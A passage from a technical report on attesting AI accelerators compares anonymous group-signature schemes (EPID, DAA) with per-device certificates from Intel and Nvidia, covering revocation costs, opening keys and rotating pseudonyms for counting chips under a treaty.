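The 257 bytes cover only the basic signature, and each entry on the signature list adds another proof. The table shows the extra exponentiations that Brickell and Li give for each entry and the total for a list of 1,000.

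| Scheme | Device, per entry | Verifier, per entry | Device, 1,000 entries | Verifier, 1,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 (RSA) | 6 | 6 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 2010 (elliptic curves) | 3 | 2 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 2010, with the proofs batched | 2 | 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

With 1,000 entries, then, a device using the 2010 scheme does about 750 times as much work as it would with an empty list.

Each entry on the list also makes the signature longer. In the 2007 scheme an entry adds three numbers of 1,632 bits and one of 208, or 638 bytes, so a list of 1,000 adds about 640 kilobytes to every signature. Elliptic curves reduce this. In *Direct Anonymous Attestation with Efficient Verifier-Local Revocation for Subscription System*, Kumar, Li and colleagues (2018) count one curve point and four numbers per entry for a later scheme by Camenisch, Drijvers and Lehmann. In their encoding each entry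 takes 192 bytes, and a signature against 1,000 entries takes about 193 kilobytes. The device also has to receive the list, which is another 128 kilobytes.

Kumar and colleagues ran that scheme on a laptop with a real TPM 2.0 chip. With 1,000 entries on the list, one signature took 342 seconds. Their monthly totals imply that the TPM accounted for about 312 of those seconds, and that a verifier needed about four seconds. The laptop's main processor did five exponentiations per entry, compared with the TPM's three, but took only about 30 seconds. Most of the delay therefore came from the TPM being slow. At the main processor's speed, the 3,000 exponentiations in the 2010 scheme would take roughly 18 seconds, which would be tolerable for a daily attestation but not for one that has to finish before a web page loads.

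### Smaller groups

Brickell and Li suggest keeping lists short by dividing devices into smaller groups, each with its own public key and lists. In their example, a group has 10,000 members and the manager revokes at most 2% of them, so the list has at most 200 entries. In the 2010 scheme, the device would then perform up to 600 extra exponentiations. With the same revocation rate, a single group of a million would have up to 20,000 entries and require up to 60,000 extra exponentiations.

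The drawback is that every signature reveals the signer's group. If a million devices are split evenly into 100 groups, a verifier can rule out 99% of them. How much this matters depends on how the issuer assigns devices. If it assigns them at random, the verifier still can't tell which of 10,000 devices signed. But if a group consists of one production batch, and most of the batch went to a single customer, the group key may be enough to identify the owner. A verifier that also knows the device's location or software can narrow the candidates further. If each group had only one device, the group's public key would identify that device, as a device certificate does.

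They also suggest starting a new group when the list reaches some threshold, such as 2% of the membership. Each member proves that it belongs to the old group and isn't on its lists, and then gets a key for the new one. Unlike in the re-keying scheme from Hewlett Packard's patent, the issuer doesn't need to know which device to leave out, because a thief whose signature is on the list can't complete the proof. The new group starts with an empty list. But every honest device has to contact the issuer and repeat the proof against the old list when it is at its longest.

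### Attempts to avoid the growing cost

Kumar and colleagues tested the older scheme to compare it with their own, LASER, in which the verifier does all the checking. Each LASER credential contains a secret number y, the revocation token, which the issuer chooses. When a device signs, it shows a random base D and the value E = D^y. If the signature turns out to be bad, the issuer searches its records for the token that satisfies D^y = E and publishes it. Verifiers then test new signatures against the published tokens, much as they test for stolen keys. The device proves nothing about the list, and signing took 348 milliseconds in the test with 1,000 entries.

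Kumar and colleagues' scheme gives up some privacy for this speed. The issuer knows every token, so it can link all the signatures made with one credential. To limit this, a device can get many credentials in advance and use each once. In their example, a user who logs in to ten services a day for a month needs 300 credentials. Obtaining these took the TPM about 95 seconds, compared with less than a second for the single credential in the older scheme.

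Giving each device many credentials also seems to weaken revocation. The issuer cannot tell which credentials belong to the same device, so publishing a token revokes only one of them. A thief who had copied all 300 could still use the other 299. If each device has just one credential, a single token revokes the device completely, but the issuer can link everything the device signs. The choice may not matter much for a subscription service, whose credentials expire at the end of the month, but it would matter more to a verifier trying to shut out a simulated chip permanently.

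Another approach is to summarise the list of permitted devices in a single short value, called an accumulator, and have each device prove that it is on the list. The proof stays the same size however many devices the manager revokes. In Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's version, every member has to update its key whenever somebody joins or leaves. Jeudy and Sanders raise a more basic problem: a verifier with only a bad anonymous signature doesn't know which device to remove. Somebody would first have to open the signature to identify the device, and EPID was designed so that nobody has that power.

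Slamanig, Spreitzer and Unterluggauer (2016), in *Linking-Based Revocation for Group Signatures*, argue that researchers have been too reluctant to rely on an authority that is always online, and that this reluctance makes revocation needlessly slow. *ShadowBlock* (2025) instead describes a system called ALPACA, in which the work of proving that a user is not on a list no longer depends on the list's length. ALPACA builds each proof on the previous one, so users don't have to start again every time. But producing the proofs is slow, and keeping them up to date is complicated.

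Quantum computers are another reason to replace EPID. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) warn that the elliptic-curve version, which they describe as broadly used to attest Intel's protected program areas (SGX enclaves), is insecure against quantum attacks. A large enough quantum computer could compute f from any B and K. Anyone who had kept a log of attestations could then link all those from the same device, including years-old ones from honest devices that nobody had revoked.

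Signatures in the replacements have so far been much larger and slower to produce. An early scheme based on lattices, a kind of mathematical structure used in several quantum-resistant systems, had signatures of about 850 megabytes. Chen and colleagues' hash-based scheme reduces this to about 11.8 megabytes with 1,000 entries on the list, but takes close to 90 seconds to sign, according to Jeudy and Sanders. Their own lattice scheme has smaller signatures because the zero-knowledge part no longer grows with the list. The device proves in zero knowledge that it formed one value correctly, then sends a short number for each entry. The verifier combines these with the public list to do the comparisons itself. Signatures still grow with each entry, but more slowly.

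### Would revocation be rare?

Brickell and Li accept that their method appears to need a lot of computation, but they think it is practical because they expect revocation to be rare. A device doesn't need to be revoked just because it is lost or stolen. And if the device protects the key in hardware, an attacker can extract it only through a physical attack, which is hard to repeat on a large scale. When they compare their scheme with a similar one, they use a list of only 10 entries.

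Three years earlier, the 2007 paper also proposed EPID for driving licences, and there Brickell and Li instead expected most revocations to be administrative, for instance because a licence had expired. Their method for handling these needs little computation. A chip that is still sound compares its own key with the list and states in its signature that the key isn't there, without proving it. This takes one exponentiation for the whole list if every entry has the issuer's base. The verifier has to trust the chip, so the method doesn't work against an extracted key.

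Kumar and colleagues assume that 0.2% of laptops are lost or stolen each month and have to be revoked. With a million subscribers, that puts 2,000 laptops on the list by the end of the month. Brickell and Li would not revoke any of them. The disagreement is about what an attestation is for. A subscription service uses the device to stand for a paying customer, so it matters who has the laptop. A verifier that only checks whether the hardware is genuine doesn't need to know that, and for this purpose Brickell and Li's first reason is a good one.

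However, the list can grow long even if few keys have been extracted, because it contains signatures rather than keys. Suppose a thief uses one extracted key to obtain 500 decryption keys, and 300 of them later turn up in copying programs. The manager then has 300 suspect signatures, but it can't tell that they all came from the same key, because the signatures are unlinkable. If it lists only one, it risks leaving other stolen keys in use. If it lists them all, every honest device has to do 900 more exponentiations per signature. If somebody later finds the key, f, the manager can add it to the private-key list and delete all 300 entries, since it can now recognise signatures made with f. Until then, a thief could slow the whole system down by deliberately leaving suspect signatures to be found.

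Brickell and Li's second reason depends on attackers having to break chips one at a time. If a design flaw lets them extract keys by software, or with a cheap physical method that works on every chip of that model, the number of stolen keys could rise from a handful to thousands within weeks. The signature list would be slowest to check when verifiers needed it most. It would also be incomplete, because it can only contain signatures that somebody has already found suspicious. The issuer would have to repair the flaw, if it could, and re-key the whole group. But a thief with an unlisted key could pass the test for joining the new group, so the issuer would also need other evidence that each applicant was a real, repaired chip.

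## The case for identifying every device

Device certificates avoid the long signature lists that can slow EPID down. The verifier only has to look up a serial number, and the device doesn't have to prove that it hasn't been revoked. Intel, which invented EPID, now uses only certificates to attest its SGX enclaves, and Nvidia uses them for its data-centre AI chips.

### Revoking by serial number

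Investigators can revoke a key from whatever evidence they happen to find:

| What they have | DAA with random bases | EPID (2010 version) | Device certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stolen key | List the key | List the key | List the serial number |
| One false attestation | Nothing to list | List the signature | List the serial number |
| An opened chip, but not its key | Re-key the whole group | List a signature from the factory, if the issuer kept one | List the serial number |

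The last row assumes that the issuer recorded which certificate belongs to which chip.

Certificates help even more when there is a lot of evidence. The thief who obtained 500 decryption keys with one EPID key left the revocation manager with 300 signatures to list. With certificates, all 300 attestations would show the same serial number, so the manager would list one number. The film service could then search its records for that number, find the other 200 requests, and cancel their decryption keys too. Under EPID, the service could identify those requests only after somebody found the attestation key.

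A record of which device made each attestation is also useful in other disputes. Suppose a machine attests in March that it is running approved firmware, and an inspector finds in June that somebody replaced the firmware in February. With certificates, the verifier can show that the false report came with this machine's certificate, and anybody with the issuer's public key can check the signature. An anonymous attestation would show only that some genuine device had signed. With the certificate, investigators would know which machine to examine, though not who was at fault, because a thief could have extracted the machine's key and signed the report with it.

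Certificates also limit how many devices a thief can imitate, and any register of AI chips would depend on that limit. To pose as a thousand chips to the same verifier, the thief would need a thousand stolen keys, because one key would show the same serial number every time.

This adds almost no work for the device. It never receives the revocation list, and it signs just as fast whether the list is empty or has 100,000 entries. The verifier has to store the list and look up a number. If each entry takes 40 bytes, 100,000 entries come to 4 megabytes. Verifiers sometimes have to make room for long lists. In release notes for its Windows software, Intel reports enlarging the enclave that checks attestations to handle them.

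Certificates should also be easier to protect against quantum computers, because they need only ordinary signatures. Quantum-resistant versions of these signatures take a few kilobytes each, whereas the hash-based replacement for EPID needs megabytes.

Finally, a verifier can check a certificate without contacting the manufacturer. It needs the manufacturer's root certificate, a recent copy of the revocation list, and usually a signed statement of which firmware is acceptable, which could all arrive on a disk. This is an advantage over the privacy CA, which must be online to certify each new temporary key. Group signatures can offer the same advantage, since anyone with the group's public key and current lists can check them offline.

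### Intel's certificate for each processor

Intel's current scheme is Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP). In the certificate specification that Intel (2020) published, each processor has a signing key that is unique to it and to its current firmware level. In a server with several processors, the key belongs to the machine as a whole. An attestation relies on a chain of signatures:

1. Intel's root key signs certificates for two intermediate authorities, one for single-processor machines and one for machines with several processors.
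2. The relevant authority signs the processor's certificate, which contains the public half of the processor's key.
3. The processor uses the secret half to sign a statement that genuine hardware created a separate attestation key.
4. The attestation key signs the report about the enclave.

Besides showing that the processor is genuine, its certificate contains a permanent 16-byte identifier, a code for the model (including any customised version), and the security version numbers of 16 components. Anyone who sees the certificate can therefore recognise the processor and work out whether its owner has missed a security update. For a server with several processors, the certificate also contains an identifier for the machine and indicates whether the owner can add more processors. It shows whether simultaneous multithreading, which lets one processor core run several threads at once, is switched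 on.

Another field shows whether Intel's registration service keeps a copy of the machine's root keys. Anyone with those keys could presumably derive the machine's signing key and sign as that machine. In DAA and EPID, by contrast, the issuer never sees the device's secret.

A verifier needs the version numbers to judge the firmware. It can check a signature without the permanent identifier, which matters more for revocation. Since the signing key changes with the firmware level, one processor can have several certificates, each with its own serial number. To shut out the processor completely, Intel would have to list all of them as revoked, or verifiers would have to reject any certificate containing the processor's permanent identifier.

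Intel publishes three revocation lists. Two intermediate authorities each have a list for the processor certificates they issue, so Intel can revoke a stolen processor key by adding one serial number to one list. The third list belongs to the root authority and covers the certificates it issues. If somebody stole an intermediate authority's key, Intel could put that authority on the root's list, and verifiers would reject every processor certificate the authority had signed.

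Each revocation list includes its date of issue and the date of the next update, so a verifier can check whether its copy is out of date. But an offline verifier won't have new entries until it gets a new copy. Waiting for certificates to expire doesn't help much, since a processor certificate lasts about seven years.

#### Which firmware is still trusted

Many security flaws affect every processor of a model, and listing those processors one at a time would be slow. Intel therefore publishes separate data on firmware levels, signed with a key that the root authority certified for this purpose. The verifier finds the entry for the processor's model and compares the processor's version numbers with those in the entry.

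Suppose the processor's certificate gives version 5 for one component and version 7 for another, and Intel's data now list 5 and 8 as the minimum versions. The second component is out of date, even though the certificate is valid and isn't on any revocation list. The verifier can refuse the attestation or give the owner time to install the update. After the update, the processor has a new signing key and a new certificate that shows the higher version number.

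This handles mass theft much better than listing keys or signatures. If a flaw in the old firmware let attackers extract thousands of signing keys, Intel could declare that firmware untrusted, and verifiers would reject all the stolen keys at once. Verifiers would also reject honest machines that hadn't been updated, but those could recover by installing the new firmware. The method fails if attackers have reached the permanent secrets from which a processor derives its keys, because they could then derive the new keys too. Intel would then have to identify the compromised processors and list them individually.

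According to Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation*, anyone who runs an attestation service can retrieve the certificates, revocation lists and firmware data from Intel and use them on their own premises, so the service can work in networks with no internet connection. In an earlier version of the page, Intel acknowledged that DCAP needs more infrastructure on the provider's side than EPID attestation did. The extra infrastructure might be a burden for a small verifier, though hardly for a cloud company.

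### How Nvidia's accelerators identify themselves

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, the chips on which companies train and run many AI models, identify themselves in a similar way. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that each chip's identity depends on a key fused onto the GPU. They describe two generations, Hopper and its successor Blackwell. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), which reports experiments on Hopper H100 chips, gives a more detailed account of how the process works:

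1. During manufacture, the factory burns a unique identity key into the chip's fuses, and Nvidia certifies it.
2. When the chip starts up, it measures its firmware and some of its security fuses, and derives an attestation key from the results. It uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.
3. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates: one for the attestation key, one for the device's identity, two for the intermediate authorities above it, and Nvidia's root certificate. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case a compromised driver has supplied a false one.
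4. The verifier checks the signatures in the chain and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of the certificates.
5. The chip signs a report containing 64 records of measurements. The verifier compares them with reference values that Nvidia has signed for that version of the driver and firmware.

The reference values serve the same purpose as Intel's firmware data. They have their own certificates, so Nvidia can revoke a set of reference values without revoking any chips.

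It remains unclear which security processor inside Nvidia's GPUs signs the reports, because the company's patents name one and a company presentation names another. A verifier sees the same result either way, but someone judging how hard it is to extract the key would want to know which is right.

#### Asking Nvidia about a certificate

Intel publishes whole lists, whereas Nvidia checks individual certificates through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The verifier sends a certificate's serial number, and the service returns a signed reply of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". A sample reply in Nvidia's *API Documentation*, for a certificate used with reference values, is valid for one day. The verifier can also include a fresh random number in its request, so that nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one.

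Nvidia's current software gives the verifier fairly detailed results. Version 2.0 of its result format, documented in Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, had a single true-or-false answer for all the checks on the chip's certificate chain. Version 3.0 shows whether the certificates are valid, expired, invalid or revoked, the reason for any revocation, the certificates' expiry date, and whether Nvidia's reply was fresh. Both versions have a field for a unique device identifier.

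The software also issues a warning when a certificate is on hold. Under the general standard for certificates, a hold is a suspension that the issuer can lift. A hold would be useful if a revocation manager suspected that somebody had stolen a chip's key. The verifier could stop relying on the chip during the investigation and accept it again if the suspicion turned out to be wrong.

Full revocation is harsher. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users whose GPU fails the revocation check to stop using the device or software and get a replacement. If a thief has copied the identity key from an honest owner's chip, the owner can't change the key, because it is in the fuses, and may have to replace an expensive accelerator that still works. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the chips' confidential mode doesn't protect against sophisticated physical attacks, so a revocation manager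 should expect to need full revocation at some point.

#### Dependence on the manufacturer

Verifiers of Nvidia GPUs still depend on Nvidia's servers, though ideally they would not need the manufacturer's server at all. A verifier can run the checking software on its own machines instead of sending attestations to Nvidia. But Intel, whose Trust Authority service offers this option for Nvidia GPUs, notes that the local software still relies on Nvidia for reference values and certificate status. If Nvidia's service went down, the verifier could use stored replies only until they expired.

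Asking about a particular serial number also reduces privacy, because Nvidia learns that somebody is checking that GPU, and when. Intel can't tell which processors a verifier is going to check when the verifier downloads one of its lists. Nvidia could remove both drawbacks by publishing downloadable lists, so they aren't an argument against certificates in general.

Some hardware lets other parties certify a device as well. Nvidia's ConnectX-9 network card has a factory-installed certificate in write-protected memory and spare slots for customers' own certificate chains, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. But Nvidia's external roots of trust, which are separate security chips, support only certificates that lead back to Nvidia, according to a later version of that documentation (Nvidia, 2026).

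A specification from the Open Compute Project, through which data-centre companies share hardware designs, lets the data-centre operator or a tenant who leases the device issue a certificate for it. The certificate stops working if somebody changes the owner's configuration or the first piece of updatable firmware, and works again if they change it back. To shut out a device permanently, an operator still needs a revocation list, but it would control that list and could revoke its own devices without asking the manufacturer.

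For a treaty, the best argument for certificates may be that the chips already have them, so verifiers could begin with the accelerators in data centres today. An anonymous scheme would need at least new firmware, a new enrolment process, and engineers to maintain cryptography that the largest company to deploy it has stopped supporting.

### How Intel and the web gave up anonymous attestation

Intel originally chose EPID for SGX to protect users' privacy (Intel, *An update on 3rd Party Attestation*, 2018), but it withdrew the scheme in stages and no longer offers a way to use it for SGX. Intel dropped EPID from the third generation of its Xeon Scalable server processors and said in a support article that all later generations would also lack it. On 2 April 2025, Intel shut down the service that checked EPID attestations from SGX. In March 2026, it removed EPID attestation from the SGX software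 development kit (Intel, 2026). It also removed the EPID library from the accompanying platform software and stopped distributing the enclaves that had enrolled devices and signed for them (Intel, 2026).

According to Intel's support article, the company dropped EPID from the newer processors mainly because data-centre customers had moved to certificates to gain more control and depend less on Intel's infrastructure. Intel's orientation guide to DCAP adds that some customers didn't want to leave decisions about trust to another company, and some ran peer-to-peer applications that worked better without a single point of verification.

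Neither of those is really an objection to anonymity. EPID customers depended on Intel because Intel ran the service that checked the signatures. In principle, Intel could have let customers check anonymous signatures themselves, since the mathematics allows it. Neither the support article nor the shutdown notice mentions slow revocation lists, so Intel's withdrawal isn't evidence that EPID's revocation failed in practice.

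The guide does give one reason related to anonymity, which is that some environments have requirements that conflict with EPID's privacy. Intel states this more directly on its current page, where it lists "Prevent platform anonymity where it is not permitted" among the uses of DCAP. Intel doesn't say which customers or rules it has in mind. A company might, for example, have to show which server handled a patient's records, but it is hard to know how common such requirements are.

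It is also hard to know how freely customers chose. Anyone who wanted a third-generation Xeon Scalable processor had to use certificates, and Intel advertises large enclaves on this family as a reason to adopt DCAP. A customer who needed a large enclave might have accepted certificates without caring about anonymity. The Xeon E-2200 and E-2300 processors would be a better test, because Intel says they could use either scheme, but Intel's explanation gives no figures on which one their owners preferred.

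Home users never chose to identify their computers. All of Intel's consumer processors that supported SGX supported EPID. Intel said it ended the EPID attestation service because many of the products that used it were past the end of their servicing lives and it wanted to concentrate on newer ones.

The other prominent retreat was in web authentication. WebAuthn is a standard that lets people sign in to websites with a security key or a phone instead of a password. It included ECDAA, an elliptic-curve version of DAA, as one way for these devices to attest. In April 2020, de Water (2020), in *Remove ECDAA?*, asked whether the standard should drop it. He had found no support for it in the Chromium and Firefox source code, and no sign of it in the public database of authentication devices. A 2018 blog post had raised security concerns about ECDAA and noted that there was still time to fix it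 because nobody had implemented it yet. Two years later, as far as de Water could tell, nobody had fixed or implemented it. The following month, JeffH (2020), in *Remove mentions of ECDAA*, recorded that the removal had gone through.

This is good evidence that DAA is hard to get adopted, since browser and device makers had a published specification and didn't use it. It is weaker evidence for device certificates, because WebAuthn didn't replace ECDAA with a requirement that every device identify itself. Manufacturers can instead give a large batch of security keys the same attestation key, which protects users' privacy with much simpler cryptography.

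#### Data-centre operators and rival states

Intel's experience is more relevant to AI chips than to home computers, because large AI accelerators are mostly in data centres. A data-centre operator checking its own servers has no reason to hide their identities from itself, and it probably has their serial numbers in its purchase records. A tenant who rents a GPU already knows which cloud company it is dealing with, so the certificate reveals only which of the company's machines it is using. An identifier on one of these accelerators doesn't usually track a person the way the Pentium III's serial number could have.

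But cloud companies' acceptance of these certificates is weak evidence that a state would accept them under a treaty. Intel's customers were identifying their machines to themselves or to businesses they had chosen to deal with. They could keep the records in-house, and that control was the main attraction of DCAP. Under a treaty, the verifier might work for a rival government, and the owner couldn't choose another verifier. A permanent identifier would let that government recognise the same chip month after month. If the certificate also contained firmware version numbers, as Intel's does, the rival would learn which machines were missing security updates and might be easiest to break into.

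## Designs between anonymity and identification

A rival government inspecting AI chips may need to check that no chip has attested twice this month, without being able to recognise the same chips next month. This requires a design that reveals less than device certificates but more than EPID, and cryptographers have worked out several. Some hide a device's identity from every verifier but let another party uncover it. Others let a verifier link a device's attestations for a limited time, which could also let inspectors count chips without identifying them.

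### Opening a signature

Most group signature schemes have an opening key, which Brickell and Li chose not to create. The holder of this key, called the opener, can work out which member made a signature. In the scheme by Boneh and colleagues, each member's key consists of two numbers, A and x, and a register records each member's A. To sign, a device encrypts its A so that only the opener can decrypt it, and proves in zero knowledge that the encrypted A belongs to a certified key. Without this proof, a thief could encrypt somebody else's A.

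A shorter variant of the scheme uses a simple method of encryption called ElGamal. In the toy group, suppose the opener's secret is 3, so that its public key is the pair 2 and 2^3 = 8. A device with A = 6 picks the random number 4 and includes two values in its signature:

2^4 = 16 and 6 · 8^4 = 12 (modulo 23).

The opener computes 16^3, which leaves 2 when divided by 23, and divides 12 by 2 to get 6. If the device picks 5 for its next signature, the two values are 9 and 4. The opener computes 9^3, which leaves 16, and divides 4 by 16 to get 6 again, because 6 · 16 = 96, which leaves 4. With numbers of realistic size, nobody else can tell that the two signatures contain the same A.

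In the basic version, the issuer generates each member's whole key, so the issuer could sign in that member's name. If the opener named a chip, its owner could blame the issuer for the signature. Boneh and colleagues describe an extension in which the member adds a secret number that the issuer never sees.

### Splitting the opening key

One response to Brickell and Li's worry about secret tracing is to divide the opening key among several managers. In the example, one manager could hold 5 and another 9, which add up to 14, or 3 modulo 11. To open the first signature, they compute 16^5 = 6 and 16^9 = 8 (modulo 23). The product is 48, or 2 modulo 23, and dividing 12 by 2 gives 6 as before. Neither manager has revealed its part of the key, so they must cooperate again to open another signature.

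This simple version fails if a manager lies. If the second manager reports 9 instead of 8, the product is 54, which leaves a remainder of 8. Dividing 12 by 8 gives 13, which might be the A of an innocent chip. Ghadafi's *Efficient Distributed Tag-Based Encryption and its Application to Group Signatures* sets out a scheme in which anyone can check each manager's contribution. The managers don't have to communicate, and anyone can combine what they publish. Even if the issuer, all the managers and every other member collude, they can't produce a signature that opens to an honest member who didn't make it.

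The scheme can require all the managers to take part, or only some of them, such as three out of five. If all five must take part, any one of them can block an investigation by refusing or by losing its part of the key, so a government that held one part could veto the opening of its own chips' attestations. If three are enough, the other managers can identify that government's chips over its objection.

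Even when the key is split, a large enough group of managers can open a signature in secret, whereas an EPID device would find its signature on the public list. Ghadafi mentions a further restriction, proposed by Sakai and colleagues, in which a separate party decides which messages the opener can trace. That party could, for example, permit opening only for attestations from one disputed inspection.

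### Revoking a device that the opener has named

An opener needs only one false attestation to identify the device whose key signed it. Verifiers see only anonymous signatures, though, so they still need a way to recognise or exclude that device's future signatures. Hewlett Packard's re-keying scheme would work, because the issuer now knows which device to leave out. An accumulator of permitted devices would work for the same reason, which answers Jeudy and Sanders's objection.

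Boneh and colleagues suggest a form of re-keying in which devices calculate their own updates. The issuer has a secret number, say 2, and chooses each A so that A^(2+x) equals a public value g. Suppose g is 2. The device that the opener named has A = 6 and x = 3, because 6^5 leaves 2. An honest device has A = 16 and x = 1, because 16^3 also leaves 2. To revoke the first device:

1. The issuer publishes its key, 6 and 3.
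2. Everyone replaces the public value g with 6.
3. The honest device divides the published 6 by its own 16, which gives 9, and raises the result to the power 1/(1 − 3). Modulo 11 this power is 5, and 9^5 leaves 8, so its new A is 8.

The new key is valid because 8^3 leaves a remainder of 6. The revoked device can't do the last step because it would have to divide by 3 − 3, which is zero.

The issuer publishes one entry for all the remaining chips, whereas in Hewlett Packard's scheme it publishes a separate update for each. A chip that has been offline must process every revocation it missed. The published entry also exposes the revoked key, which carries the same risk as publishing a stolen DAA key together with its credential. Boneh and colleagues mention an alternative that avoids this, in which only verifiers receive the list and each entry is only part of the key.

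Opening has another weakness when an investigator wants to find everything a suspect has signed. Suppose the film service wants to find all 500 requests made with one stolen key. If the opener can only open signatures one at a time, it has to open every signature in the log, which also identifies all the honest customers. Kiayias, Tsiounis and Yung solve this in *Traceable Signatures* by letting the group manager release a secret that can be used to recognise one member's signatures and nobody else's. Several investigators can use it to search different logs at the same time, but they can't sign with it. If the manager publishes the secret, verifiers can use it as a revocation entry. Members can also prove that they made a particular signature without exposing their others, which might help an owner show which attestations came from her chip and not from a thief.

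### Limiting how often a key can sign

Heavy use of a stolen key may expose the theft without anyone opening a signature. In the checking service that Camenisch proposed in 2004, a device shows the service a long-lived pseudonym and receives a single-use credential, which it later shows to a verifier under a random base.

To stop owners from trading these single-use credentials, the issuer puts a number unique to the device in the device's DAA credential. The checking service signs the same number into the single-use credential without seeing the number, and the device later proves to the verifier that the two match. The single-use credential contains the verifier's name, so nobody can use it with two verifiers. The TPM's host computer does the extra work, and the TPM needs no changes.

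The verifier can run the checking service itself, because it can't link the service's records to its own. This assumes that the device waits between collecting a credential and using it, since otherwise the timing would link the records.

If the service sees a pseudonym too often, it can stop issuing credentials to it. Unlike an ordinary DAA ban, this shuts the key out of every verifier that requires those credentials. But a verifier that catches a single false attestation can't tell the service which pseudonym to ban, because the service never saw the credential's serial number. A thief who stays below the limit therefore won't be banned. He could also save up credentials and use them after a ban. An expiry date would stop this, though Camenisch sees no strong reason for credentials to expire, since each works only once.

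*How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) describes a scheme in which users don't have to keep contacting a checking service. Each user obtains a "dispenser" that produces a fixed number of anonymous tokens per period and refills itself when the next period begins. Verifiers can always recognise a reused token, but the scheme protects the anonymity of honest users who occasionally reuse one by mistake. If a thief copied a dispenser into a thousand simulated chips, the copies would presumably have to share one chip's allowance.

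### Pseudonyms that change every period

Short-lived pseudonyms can also reduce the computation needed for revocation. In *Fast Revocation of Attribute-Based Credentials for Both Users and Verifiers*, Lueks, Alpár and colleagues describe a scheme designed for identity cards, where revocation lists can be very long. Belgium's list had more than 375,000 entries for just over 10 million citizens. At that length, the 2010 version of EPID would need over a million extra exponentiations for every signature.

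Each card contains a secret revocation number r, separate from the secret it signs with. The scheme divides time into periods, and the card computes a new base for each verifier in each period. It sends the verifier this base raised to the power r, and does not present itself to the same verifier again until the next period.

A revocation authority keeps the r of every revoked card. For each period, it sends each verifier a list of the pseudonyms that revoked cards would show that verifier. If r is 7 and a verifier's base is 4 on Monday and 3 on Tuesday, the authority sends it 8 for Monday and 2 for Tuesday. The verifier only has to look up each pseudonym it receives in the list, as it would a serial number.

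Since the verifier never learns r, it can't find the card's past activity in its log. In ordinary DAA, by contrast, listing a key exposes all its past attestations. The authority also sorts each list so that an entry's position doesn't show which card it belongs to.

Most of the extra work falls on the authority. Lueks and colleagues computed about 50,000 pseudonyms a second on one processor core. At that rate, producing a list of 10,000 revoked cards for each of 450 verifiers would take a minute and a half. They estimated that the scheme would add about 0.4 seconds to a smart card's response time, which was already between 1 and 1.5 seconds. A list with two million entries takes 64 megabytes, or 6 megabytes if the verifier accepts wrongly rejecting about one honest card in 100,000.

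The authority still needs to obtain r. The owner of a lost card can supply it from a printed copy, but a thief who has extracted a chip's key won't hand it over. Lueks and colleagues therefore allow for an escrow agent that stores every card's r. The agent takes the pseudonym from a false attestation and tries each stored r until one matches. At the speed they measured, searching a million chips would take 20 seconds. But the agent can identify any honest card in the same way, so it is as powerful as an opener.

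#### Why the device must compute the base

A verifier that could choose the bases could defeat the scheme by recognising a device from one period to the next. Suppose it sends a device the base 2 on Monday and the base 4 on Tuesday. A device with r = 7 returns 13 and then 8. Since 4 is 2 squared, the verifier squares 13 to get 169, which leaves 8 when divided by 23, and so recognises the device. The same method works with numbers of any size. To prevent it, the device computes each base by hashing the period and the verifier's name, so the bases have no known relation to one another.

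The device also has to know roughly what time it is, or a verifier could ask for an old period's pseudonym and look it up in its own records. Smart cards have no clock, so Lueks and colleagues have the revocation authority sign a statement of when each period begins and ends. The card remembers the latest start time it has seen and refuses any period that ended before then.

#### Translating pseudonyms

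Sometimes a pseudonym needs to be linkable across verifiers, but only by an authorised party. Austria's electronic identity system gives each citizen a different identifier in each sector of government, and a central authority can translate between them. The authority currently computes the identifiers itself, answering more than 2.5 billion queries a year, so it can see who logs in where and when. *bPk#* (Krenn, Lesaignoux and Ramacher, 2026) proposes letting citizens compute their own identifiers. Each pseudonym comes with an encrypted identity that the authority can open, and a proof that both are genuine. Producing a pseudonym and its proof took about 5 milliseconds on a laptop processor, and checking the proof took about 8.

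For chips, this would solve the problem of passing a ban from one verifier to another. If the first verifier bans pseudonym 13, the authority can open it and work out that the same device uses pseudonym 2 with the second verifier. However, in Krenn and colleagues' design, the authority generates every user's secret key, because Austrians must have identifiers from birth. An authority that did this for chips could forge their attestations. The Austrian system also has no procedure for revoking a compromised key, and Krenn and colleagues only outline how to add one by updating keys over time.

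### Counting keys under a shared name

Suppose every AI chip under an agreement attests with the same name, such as "inspection round 1", instead of a separate name for each verifier. Each key then produces exactly one pseudonym, different from every other key's, so the number of distinct pseudonyms is the number of keys that have signed. Camenisch, Lueks and colleagues don't propose inspecting AI chips this way, but the method follows from the properties of their pseudonyms.

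Three chips in the toy group might produce these results, if the name for the first round gives the base 4 and the name for the second gives 3:

| Chip's secret f | Pseudonym in round 1 | Pseudonym in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 12 | 13 |
| 3 | 18 | 4 |

The inspectors see only the pseudonyms and count three in each round. With keys of realistic size, they can't tell which pseudonym in round 2 belongs to the chip whose pseudonym was 8 in round 1.

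Copying a key doesn't raise the count. If the owner runs 97 simulated chips with the key f = 7 alongside the three real ones, the inspectors receive 100 attestations in the first round. But 98 of them show the pseudonym 8, so the count is still three. A chip that attests twice because of a network fault also counts only once.

All the sites have to use the same name. If the northern site's name gives the base 4 and the southern site's gives 3, the chip with f = 7 shows 8 in the north and 2 in the south. If it were moved from one site to the other between counts, the inspectors would count it twice. Under a shared name it shows 8 at both sites, and the inspectors can remove the duplicate when they combine their lists. Different teams can do this without seeing any serial numbers, though they learn that the same key appeared at two sites. To keep other activity unlinkable, chips would have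 to use random bases for routine attestations and the shared name only for the count.

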